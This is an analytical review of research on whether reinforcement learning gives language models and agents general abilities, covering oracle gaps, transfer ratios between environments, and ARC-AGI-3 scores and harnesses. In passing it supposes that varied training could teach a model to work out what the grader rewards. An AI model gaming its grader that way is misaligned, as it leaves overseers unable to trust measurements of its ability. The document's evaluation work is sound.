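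On long tasks, new abilities may be hard to distinguish from more reliable use of existing ones. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If RL raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but its ability to do the whole task is, in practice, new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and supports it with experiments in which RL improved simple skills and the model then solved complex problems it couldn't solve before.

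An agent that reliably does what its predecessor could do once in 200 attempts is more dangerous, even if RL only elicited a skill the model already had.

### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, questioned the tests in a different way. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, which they call the oracle, on the test questions themselves. Then they gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) is the oracle's lead as a share of its own score:

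OPG = (oracle's score − normally trained model's score) / oracle's score

One of the benchmarks was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91.72% when trained on the training questions and 91.87% when trained on the test questions. The OPG is (91.87 − 91.72) / 91.87, or 0.16%. Each score has a margin of about 0.3 points from sampling alone, so the two are indistinguishable.

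The OPG would also be small if RL had done nothing, but RL raised the score here. From a starting score of 88.40%, training on the training questions added 3.32 points and training on the test questions added 3.47, so the model got 96% of the gain from training on the test questions without seeing them.

Results were similar on the three other main benchmarks, where this model's OPG never exceeded 0.7%. The OPG also stayed near zero with another RL algorithm, with a Llama model, and on medicine and logic questions.

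Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, gave much larger gaps. On GSM8K the scores were 75.36% and 79.04%, an OPG of 4.66%. On MATH, the larger collection that MATH-500 comes from, the OPG was 34.58%. These gaps are weak evidence that imitation generally leads to memorization and RL doesn't, because this version of fine-tuning worked poorly. On both benchmarks, the fine-tuned models scored well below the untrained one, even when they had trained on the test. On HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, the fine-tuned oracles and the untrained models have the same scores to two decimal places at both sizes, which may be a copying error.

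### Harder, less familiar and altered problems

Chen and colleagues then ran three further tests, which they interpret as evidence that RL's skills are brittle.

One study sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate 7B model on each. The five models had almost the same average scores, from 78.6% to 80.1%, but their scores differed on the hardest problems, level 5. The model trained on level 1 scored 52% on those problems, the same as before training, while the model trained on level 5 scored 64%.

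But that 64% is the model's score on the problems it trained on. On new level 5 problems it scored 52.5%, against 50% for the untrained model. There appear to be 40 problems per level, so that is a difference of one problem, and memorization may explain most of the 12-point gain. The smaller 3B model's result is more encouraging, because training on level 5 raised its score on new level 5 problems from 22.5% to 47.5%. The reported version of each model is the one that did best on this test, which inflates the gain, but probably not by 25 points.

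The models were trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five groups of problems that were less and less similar in meaning to the training set. The 7B model's gain shrank from 7.25 points on the closest group to 1.25 on the fourth, and on the fifth it scored 2.5 points lower than before training. The 3B model showed the same decline. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, which is weak evidence that training hurt performance on distant problems. The steady decline in both models is more convincing.

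Chen and colleagues rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held. One problem redefined the number of divisors of 12 so that the answer was 5, but the model used the ordinary rule and answered 6. The RL-trained 7B model scored 74.8% on normal problems and 41.2% on altered ones. They conclude that the model recites instead of reasoning, but a model that only recited would score far less than 41%. They also report no score for the model before RL on the altered problems, so the result doesn't show whether RL made this weakness better or worse.

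### What a near-zero OPG means

Chen and colleagues interpret the near-zero OPG as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant. If the test questions are the training questions with different names and numbers, holding them out makes no difference. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a study of Qwen models' internal workings, describes two benchmark problems that both ask for a ratio as a percentage and differ only in their story. The decline in the distribution test also supports this interpretation, because a gain that depends on similar questions should shrink as questions become less similar.

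The opposite reading is that RL taught the model something general, such as checking its work, which it could learn equally well from either set, so seeing the test would help it little. The 7B model's result on MATH fits both readings. Training on a tenth of the questions gave it 4.8 of the 5.2 points it gained from all of them, perhaps because the other questions were repetitive or because a general habit takes few examples to learn. On GSM8K, a tenth of the questions gave only 0.4 of the 3.3 points.

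A third possibility is that this RL training was too brief or too gentle for the model to memorize anything. The oracle scored only 74.0% on MATH after practising on those same questions with feedback on which answers were right, so it can hardly have memorized them. Yue and colleagues' table suggests that the gap between practised and new problems can grow with training. After 150 steps, their model's pass@1 was only 1 point higher on practised problems than on new ones. After 450 steps it was 14 points higher, which is a third of the score on practised problems. A low OPG from one training run therefore doesn't show that the benchmark, or RL in general, will always produce a low OPG.

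### Internal features shared across tasks

The best evidence that RL teaches something general is that models trained with it on maths also improve at other subjects. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They trained copies of the same models on the same maths data, some with RL and some with supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 78.5% on science questions before training, 89.5% after RL and 51.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

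They then used a tool called a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of two or more models in terms of one shared list of features, or recurring patterns. Fine-tuning created many new features and discarded old ones, whereas RL mostly kept the existing features and changed their strength. To find the features behind the wider improvement, Shi and colleagues:

1. collected the questions in each of five non-maths tests that the RL model got right and the starting model got wrong;
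2. measured which features were more active in the RL model on those questions;
3. kept only the features that stood out in all five tests, which left 50 in the 4B model and 16 in a 7B model.

Switching these features off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions they had newly learned to answer. Turning them up in the starting models, without further training, let those models answer 12.5% to 56% of the same questions. The effects also appeared on two tests that had not been used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues infer that the starting models already had the knowledge but did not use it.

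The choice of questions exaggerates these effects. The RL model got all of them right and the starting model got all of them wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the starting model's. On multiple-choice questions, a starting model that merely switched to another option would often be right by chance. Disturbing the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the effect is specific to the original features.

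Another of their scores suggests that RL may have taught something general but quite modest. RL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a common-sense test from 20.1% to 50.5%. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The 7B model started at 77.6% on the same test and didn't improve with RL. A model that knows a lot of science probably has some common sense too, so RL may mainly have taught the smaller model to answer in the form the test required.

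This change is real and doesn't come from memorizing test questions, so it satisfies the second premise. But like the careful typing in the courier game, it isn't the sort of ability that would make an agent dangerous.

### How far these findings apply to frontier models

All of these experiments used small open models, most with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The largest, in Yue and colleagues' study, had 32 billion. Some of the findings are likely to apply better than others to the most advanced systems.

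Contamination probably affects other models too, since any developer that trains on internet text has the same problem, and it affects coding tests as well as maths. The random-reward results vary so much between models that one model's results are a poor guide to another's, though a random-reward control would be worth running on any model. The fall in pass@256 is the least safe finding to extend, because it comes from fairly short training on single answers. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training, or agents that act over many turns, could lead to new abilities. Chen and colleagues say they did not test closed frontier models, and a stronger model might cope much better with their altered rules.

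Outsiders can't easily settle these questions. They need the starting model to compare pass@k before and after RL, and companies often keep that model private. They would also have to train it to measure the OPG or run a random-reward control. If they have access to the finished model, they can still test it on shortened questions or new ones. Those tests can show that a model is recalling answers, but they can't separate what RL added from what the model could already do.

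## Transfer to environments absent from training

A model can gain real skill from RL and still be no better at anything outside the environment it practised in. Testing the third premise therefore means training an agent in some environments and measuring it in others. The transfer ratio summarizes the result:

transfer ratio = average gain in held-out environments / average gain in trained environments

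If training adds 40 points in the environments where the agent practised and 10 points in new ones, the ratio is 25%. At 100%, the agent would improve as much in new environments as in familiar ones. A negative ratio means training made the agent worse in new environments.

### Training in one environment and testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer in the 3B and 7B sizes of Qwen2.5. They used five environments, all in text:

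- In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a product that matches a request.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it gathers and combines items, as in the game Minecraft.
- In ALFWorld, it does household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object.
- In BabyAI, it follows instructions in a simple grid world.

They used GRPO to train a separate copy of each model in each of the five environments, then tested every copy in all five. The table shows the 7B model's starting scores and how many points training in each environment added or removed.

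| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The five gains in the trained environments, on the diagonal, average 41.5 points. The other 20 figures average 3.4 points, so the transfer ratio is 3.4 / 41.5, or 8%. For the 3B model, the averages are 50.7 and 3.3, and the ratio is 7%.

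Transfer within an environment was far stronger. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how often the 7B model solved them before training. Training only on easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Over the five environments, training on easy tasks added 39.7 points on hard tasks, 88% of the 45.0 points gained by training on the hard tasks themselves. An evaluator who tested only harder tasks from the same environment would conclude that the agent generalizes very well, and would miss the 8% result for new environments.

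The largest gain outside a trained environment was in WebShop after training on SearchQA. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole request into the shop's search box and got irrelevant products. The trained model had learned to write short queries and pick the important details out of long results. This is a real skill, but it transferred because both environments have a search box.

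Almost any training improved performance on TextCraft and BabyAI, but little of it helped on ALFWorld or SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to a lack of feedback in the last two environments. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, so an agent can learn little from its mistakes.

### A case where training did harm

The 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25 after it trained on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues explain that the agent came to depend on the list of available actions BabyAI provides at each step. WebShop provides no such list, and the agent often failed to produce valid actions there.

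That explanation can't be complete, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each task, which reduces sampling noise but not training noise, so one unlucky run could have caused the fall. Their later runs make this less likely and suggest that the harm to the larger model is real. A 7B model that had already trained on TextCraft dropped from 38.3 to 23.0 on WebShop after further training on BabyAI, and one that had trained on ALFWorld dropped from 34.3 to 25.7.

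The average is 3.4 points, but individual changes exceed 18 points in both directions. The largest drop is the relevant result for accident risk, and the largest gain is the relevant one for dangerous abilities.

### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model on two environments in sequence, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The model usually maintained its performance in the first environment. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly higher than after training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. There were exceptions, such as a drop in its TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6 after further training on SearchQA.

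Each of these models was tested in the three environments it had never trained in. The average gain over all 60 tests was 3.8 points, hardly more than the 3.4 points after training in only one environment. The order of training sometimes mattered a lot. A model that trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 on TextCraft, while one that trained in the opposite order scored 25.0.

Training on a mixture of all five environments produced good scores in all of them, about as good as training on them in sequence. This is useful for building an agent for those five environments, but it can't test transfer because none of them was held out of training.

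### A study in which every other score fell

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at Meta with Llama 3.1-8B, repeating each run with three seeds. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target). Before training, the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first had it imitate expert solutions there, along with samples of play from WebShop and ALFWorld.

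From this starting point, RL added 36.3 points on average in the trained environment. All 12 scores in the other environments fell, by an average of 4.4 points, which makes the transfer ratio −12%. (The paper gives two different figures for one of the 12 scores, and the lower one would make the ratio −15%.)

Most of these drops in score measure forgetting, because the model had already practised in every environment except Sokoban during the imitation stage. After RL in one of the other three environments, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to between 9.0 and 12.0. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the same RL left the Sokoban score about the same or slightly higher. So the imitation stage partly protected what the model had learned in the environments it covered, but made the model's ability in Sokoban easier to lose.

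The different starting points may also explain why Xi and colleagues found small gains where Liu and colleagues found losses. Training on one game can teach a model that is new to all of them basic habits, such as giving valid commands, that help in the others. If the model already has those habits, it gains less from the training and has more skills it could lose. The two teams also used different model families, so this explanation is only a guess.

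Liu and colleagues reduced the loss of performance outside the trained environment with little extra effort, by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall, to what the agent read in half of the training episodes. In the nine comparisons they made from the same starting point, this cut the average loss from 5.1 points to 2.8. The added details presumably taught the agent to look for the information that matters instead of relying on a fixed layout. Step-by-step reasoning during training also helped preserve performance in other environments.

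The realism of the training environment seemed to matter little. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, but training on it did less damage than training on ALFWorld's realistic household tasks. Liu and colleagues think the important properties are how much information the agent has to read and how far ahead it has to plan. They compared only four environments, so many other differences could explain the ranking, and they call this part of their evidence indicative, not conclusive.

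### A model that predicts environments

A far higher ratio comes from the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). In one experiment, the team gave a 35-billion-parameter model RL on data from computer terminals alone, and then tested it in three other domains as well. (MCP is a standard way for models to call outside tools.)

| Domain | Before RL | After RL on terminal data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
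| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | +14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | +11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | +11.8 |
| MCP tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | +5.0 |

The three untrained domains gained 9.4 points on average, so the transfer ratio is 9.4 / 14.2, or 66%.

But these scores measure how well the model predicts an environment's responses, not how well it acts. The model read the history of a session and an agent's next action, and had to write what the environment would return, such as a command's output. Another model compared this prediction with the real output and graded it on format, accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The task and grading criteria were therefore the same in all four domains, and only the subject matter changed. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, the agent's commands and goals changed as well.

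The Qwen Team argues that RL strengthened general knowledge of how environments work, such as how errors spread from one step to the next. It also reports that the gains in other domains appeared within the first ten training steps, which seems too quick for the model to have learned much about how computers behave. The model may mostly have learned how to do the prediction task, such as how long and how literal an answer should be.

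In a second experiment, more relevant to agents, the team trained the model with RL to predict environments, then tested it without further training on seven benchmarks in which it had to act. Scores rose on all seven. On the three benchmarks whose domains were absent from the prediction training, they rose from 53.6 to 64.9, from 39.8 to 49.4 and from 62.3 to 71.3.

An example suggests how this could work. Both versions of the model had to set up a mailing list on a server that was rejecting the list's address. The original version wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and tried variations until time ran out. The retrained version predicted that the server would reject the address before looking up any route, and fixed the list of accepted addresses instead. Across many such tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9%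 to 78.3%.

However, the experiment began with an unfinished in-house version of the model. The standard Qwen3.5 model of the same size scored 65.4 and 47.9 on the first two of those three benchmarks, almost the same as the in-house version after prediction training. So prediction training may only have produced gains that the usual later stages of training would have. A run with an equal amount of ordinary RL would show whether prediction training has an effect that ordinary RL doesn't.

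The Qwen Team also used Qwen-AgentWorld, its fully trained prediction model, as a simulator for training other agents. It trained search agents entirely in invented worlds, including one with a smartphone market in 2029, where every search result was made up. On real search tasks, the score of a 35B agent rose from 34.0 to 50.3. This is strong transfer from simulated to real search, but the agent had the same tools and the same kind of goal in both settings.

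### Training agents to learn from failed attempts

Ordinary RL treats each attempt at a task separately. Meta-RL instead trains an agent to get better over several attempts, in the hope that this ability to adapt will carry over to new tasks. The method in Jiang, Jiang and colleagues' *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) works like this:

1. The agent attempts a task.
2. If it fails, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong.
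3. It tries the same task again with its notes and its record of the earlier attempt, up to three attempts in all.
4. The algorithm gives each attempt credit for its own reward and part of the rewards that follow.

With their default setting, the credit for the first attempt is:

G₁ = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃

Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns from the three attempts. If the first attempt fails and the second earns a reward of 1, the first still gets 0.6 credit. An informative attempt can therefore earn credit even when it fails.

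Jiang and colleagues trained a 4B Qwen model on four types of ALFWorld task and tested it on two others. It succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary RL. On tasks with two objects, the figures were 50.2% and 36.0%. These were new types of task in a familiar environment, so the result can't be compared with the 8%. Jiang and colleagues mention agents that adapt to completely new environments only as a possibility for later work.

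The meta-RL agent's advantage came largely from the extra attempts. In Minesweeper, it succeeded on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, against 52.0% for the best agent trained with ordinary RL. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4% of the time against 55.1%, a lead that tests allowing only one attempt would not show.

In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to act, while also training it to predict what the environment would show after each of its actions. The prediction training used data that RL had produced anyway and added about 2% to the training time.

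A 1.5B model was trained on ALFWorld and tested on WebShop. It bought the right product 5.2% of the time before training, 5.7% after ordinary RL, and 10.8% after training with the combined method. But prompting the untrained model to reason before each action raised its success rate to 11.3%, so the combined method did no better than prompting alone.

### Scales, ceilings and earlier exposure

For WebShop, Lu and colleagues report both a success rate and an average score that gives partial credit. The transfer ratio depends heavily on which measure we use.

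| Training on ALFWorld | Ratio from WebShop success rate | Ratio from WebShop score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 1% | −15% |
| RL with prediction | 8% | 29% |

The gain on ALFWorld is the same in both columns. Both columns are correct, but a point of partial credit is not equivalent to a point of success. Xi and colleagues' ratio has the same weakness, because WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit and the other three environments don't.

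Ceiling effects also distort the ratio. BabyAI accounted for about 60% of the 7B model's total gain in environments it wasn't trained on. The model scored 67.0 there before training, and direct training added only 21.8 points. Training elsewhere added 10.6 points on average, about half as much. In ALFWorld, direct training added 65.4 points, while training elsewhere lowered the score by 1.4. To adjust for this, we can divide each environment's gain from training elsewhere by its gain from direct training and average the five results, which gives 12% instead of 8%. Excluding the tests on BabyAI gives 4%. All three figures are low, but the highest is three times the lowest.

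A ceiling in the trained environment raises the ratio instead, because an agent that already scores 92% there has little left to gain but can still improve elsewhere.

The hardest problem is deciding what counts as unseen. An environment can be absent from RL and still be familiar, because pretraining text contains a lot about shops, kitchens and computer terminals. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a study of RL environments, reports strong transfer in maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, and very little in abstract logic, which is rarer. A high transfer ratio may therefore mean that RL in one environment taught the model to use what it had already learned about another in pretraining. The agent would still be more capable, but the ratio would be a poor guide to how it handles an unfamiliar environment.

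### The dispute over training in thousands of environments

Most of these experiments used one or two environments and models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. AI companies train much larger models on far more tasks, and people have long disagreed about whether training on so many tasks will produce general ability.

The case for expecting such transfer relies on the history of language models. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agree with sceptics that RL at the time generalized poorly. But they point out that language models also needed special training for each task until OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a huge range of text, after which it could pick up new tasks from a few examples. They expect RL in thousands of diverse environments to give models a similar ability to adapt to new tasks.

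Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice RL would involve if it used as much computing power as leading companies use for pretraining. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of non-stop work. RL at the scale of pretraining would involve about a thousand times more, or roughly 6,000 years of tasks, which they round up to 10,000 because the estimate is so uncertain.

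To get that many tasks, they propose having models rebuild existing software from a detailed description, since a program can check whether the copy behaves like the original. They doubt that this alone would teach high-level management or planning outside software. (Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments, so it would profit if they were right about the need for more.)

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and didn't generalize well to other text, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and generalized well. Amodei thinks RL is now going through the same change, as companies move from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, an environment for office software is meant to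 help the model generalize rather than to teach it that software, just as a web page in pretraining isn't there to teach that page.

Drawing loosely on the views of the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, Patel argued to Amodei that a system that could learn the way people do wouldn't need specially built environments to learn how to use Excel or a web browser. Companies keep building them, which to Patel suggests that something is missing. Amodei replied that pretraining poses the same puzzle, because models read vastly more words than any person does, yet it worked. That is a good reply to the claim that inefficient learning can't produce general ability, but it doesn't show that RL will produce it.

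Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less confident in scale alone. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research to follow.

### Tasks without a checker

A related dispute concerns tasks that no program can score, such as judging whether a proof is clear. RL with verifiable rewards can't train on these directly, so progress on them depends on transfer from tasks that a program can score. The researcher Gavin Leech has guessed that less than 10% of the improvement carries over. Xi and colleagues' similar figure of 8% doesn't support this guess, because their held-out environments all had automatic scoring.

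Leech's guess drew several replies in an online discussion:

- One person pointed to how well Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, could explain a paper or suggest follow-up experiments, and doubted that a model without RL could do as well. Leech accepted that RL helps but had meant a much larger kind of generalization.
- Another mentioned that Claude had improved at Pokémon games. Leech suspected that companies train on any benchmark that gets a lot of attention, but accepted a public statement that Claude had never trained on Pokémon.
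- A third estimate was that matching direct training on a nearby task without a checker would take 3 to 10 times as many examples with one.
- A fourth view was that RL teaches some general habits, such as reading the documentation before writing code and testing the result, while its biggest improvements are specific to the task. Someone else added backtracking, meaning that the model notices a mistake and returns to an earlier step.

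The third estimate is more compatible with Leech's than it looks. If ten times as many examples are needed, each example transfers weakly, but a company with enough computing power could still train on that many. A low ratio therefore slows progress on tasks without a checker but doesn't necessarily stop it.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't, but he gave no figures. He also described how this could fall short, with models mastering every task that can be checked but only some of the others.

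### What counts as another environment

Some of the disagreement is about what companies would add to training. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with different rules. It argues that general agents need the last. Rebuilding a thousand programs might then count as a thousand tasks in one environment, and so be a weaker test of Barnett and colleagues' prediction than it appears. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that much of this work keeps the harness fixed, so agents may also need practice with different tools and memory.

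There is still little direct evidence on breadth. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained one version of Llama 3.1-8B on 25,000 real programming problems and another on 20,000 synthetic ones spread over four environments. The second version did better on maths tests, which neither had trained on. But its problems were both synthetic and more varied, so variety may not be the cause. *Connect the Dots* (2026) and *State2State* (2026) also found some improvement in environments absent from training, and both describe this as early work on small models. In *EnvScaler* (2026), synthetic tool environments raised scores on three agent benchmarks, but learning from examples had already added 4 to 12 points before RL began.

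Xi and colleagues found that training on two environments instead of one didn't improve transfer. This is discouraging for those who expect varied training to produce general skills, but it doesn't refute them. Someone who had tested GPT-1 would also have found poor transfer, and would have been wrong to expect the same of GPT-3. The analogy could still fail, because the internet already contained varied text, while people have to build environments or find ways to generate them. Varied training could also reinforce the wrong general strategy, such as working out what the grader rewards.

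Outsiders can't compute a transfer ratio for the leading models because, as Leech pointed out, they don't know which environments the models were trained on. Testing the models on unfamiliar games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, avoids part of this problem because it measures how they handle novelty without requiring a full list of their training environments.

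## ARC-AGI-3 and unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit founded by AI researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, launched it in March 2026. The foundation's staff invented the games and keep many of them secret, so they are probably new to any company's model. This makes the benchmark a test of the third premise, and it is the best-known one for the most advanced models.

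### A grid, a few actions and no stated goal

On each turn, the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and a list of legal actions. The actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the agent what the colors represent, what the keys do, or what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the agent had to learn in earlier ones.

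The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also ran random play for a million steps to make sure that luck couldn't beat any level after the tutorial.

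Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on an unpublished "semi-private" set, though the companies' servers receive these games during the test. There is also a competition with stricter conditions. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), entries play undisclosed games for up to nine hours on one graphics chip, with no network access.

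### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the metric, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed when they first met the game. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking is free. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline / agent's actions)²

An unfinished level scores 0, and no level can score more than 1.15. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished.

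Suppose six people finish a level in 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 and 30 actions. The baseline is 20, the higher of the two middle values. An agent that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 0.64, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25.

Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. If this was level 4 of a six-level game, and the agent matched the baseline on the first three levels but never finished the fifth, its score for the game would be:

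(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.64) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 8.56 / 21, or 41%

The total is the average over all the games.

Squaring the ratio penalizes blind search. Scarfe, who interviewed the team behind an early contest winner, says the winning entry relied on brute force and its performance collapsed once the organizers began scoring efficiency. But squaring also makes low scores ambiguous. An agent that finished every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would score about 8%, while one that used 1.26 times the baseline would score about 63%.

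A score of 100% is well above typical human performance. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two people beat each one. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, lists results for ten players of a game called wa30. Five finished all nine levels, and the others finished five to eight. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

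### Scores from March to December 2026

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. For the "standard" column, ARC Prize used its own general-purpose harness. For the last column, it used a "Provider Adapter", which works with the memory features of the company's own system.

| Results from | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
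| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The launch figure comes from Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). The May figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the June figure is from Karten's *Continual Harness*. OpenAI published the July score, and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% in November, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) summarizes the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

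Two changes to the test make the earliest and latest scores slightly hard to compare, though neither comes close to explaining the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best of ten players as the baseline, and it later switched to the median. In the six-player example, the second-best player took 16 actions, so the old rule would have given the agent 0.41 instead of 0.64. The July and September descriptions of the official harness also differ a little.

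### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points. ARC Prize ran the model with different amounts of reasoning, and the gap appeared at every level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The scores with the adapter are within 1.5 points of one another, so the result isn't due to one lucky run. With the standard harness, the model scores much higher when it reasons for longer.

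An experiment on the older GPT-5.6 Sol helps to explain this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two things that the official harness did:

1. After every action, it deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them.
2. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, it dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost sight of its early moves.

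OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarizes a long record instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. It also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than it looked, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games suggest the same thing. Extra thinking time should help a model a lot if it has to work out the game afresh on every turn, and much less if it can remember its conclusions.

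OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their reasoning retained. The official harness was therefore itself unfamiliar to them, and they may have lost some of their score because they failed to generalize from one harness to another. The agent that came to depend on BabyAI's list of available actions had a similar problem.

### Systems that turn a game into a program

Other teams added much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema, which makes a model work roughly as follows:

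1. It decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track.
2. It writes the game's rules as a program.
3. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far.
4. It plans moves inside the program, tries them in the real game, and revises the program when a prediction fails.

With Schema, and no changes to the models' weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the higher result. Still, the reruns can't account for most of the rise from 13.3%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists other systems that scored 99.0% to 100% on the public games, at costs of $400 to $2,986.

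The model still matters a great deal. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that a simpler harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by about 72 points, to 85.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with the same approach, about 35 points lower.

These scores all come from the public games, which seem to be easier for models than the hidden ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set under the official harness but 7.8% on the semi-private one. The developers could also study the public games while they built their systems, and gains made that way may not carry over to unfamiliar games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed around but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

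### Whether a harness result is the model's ability

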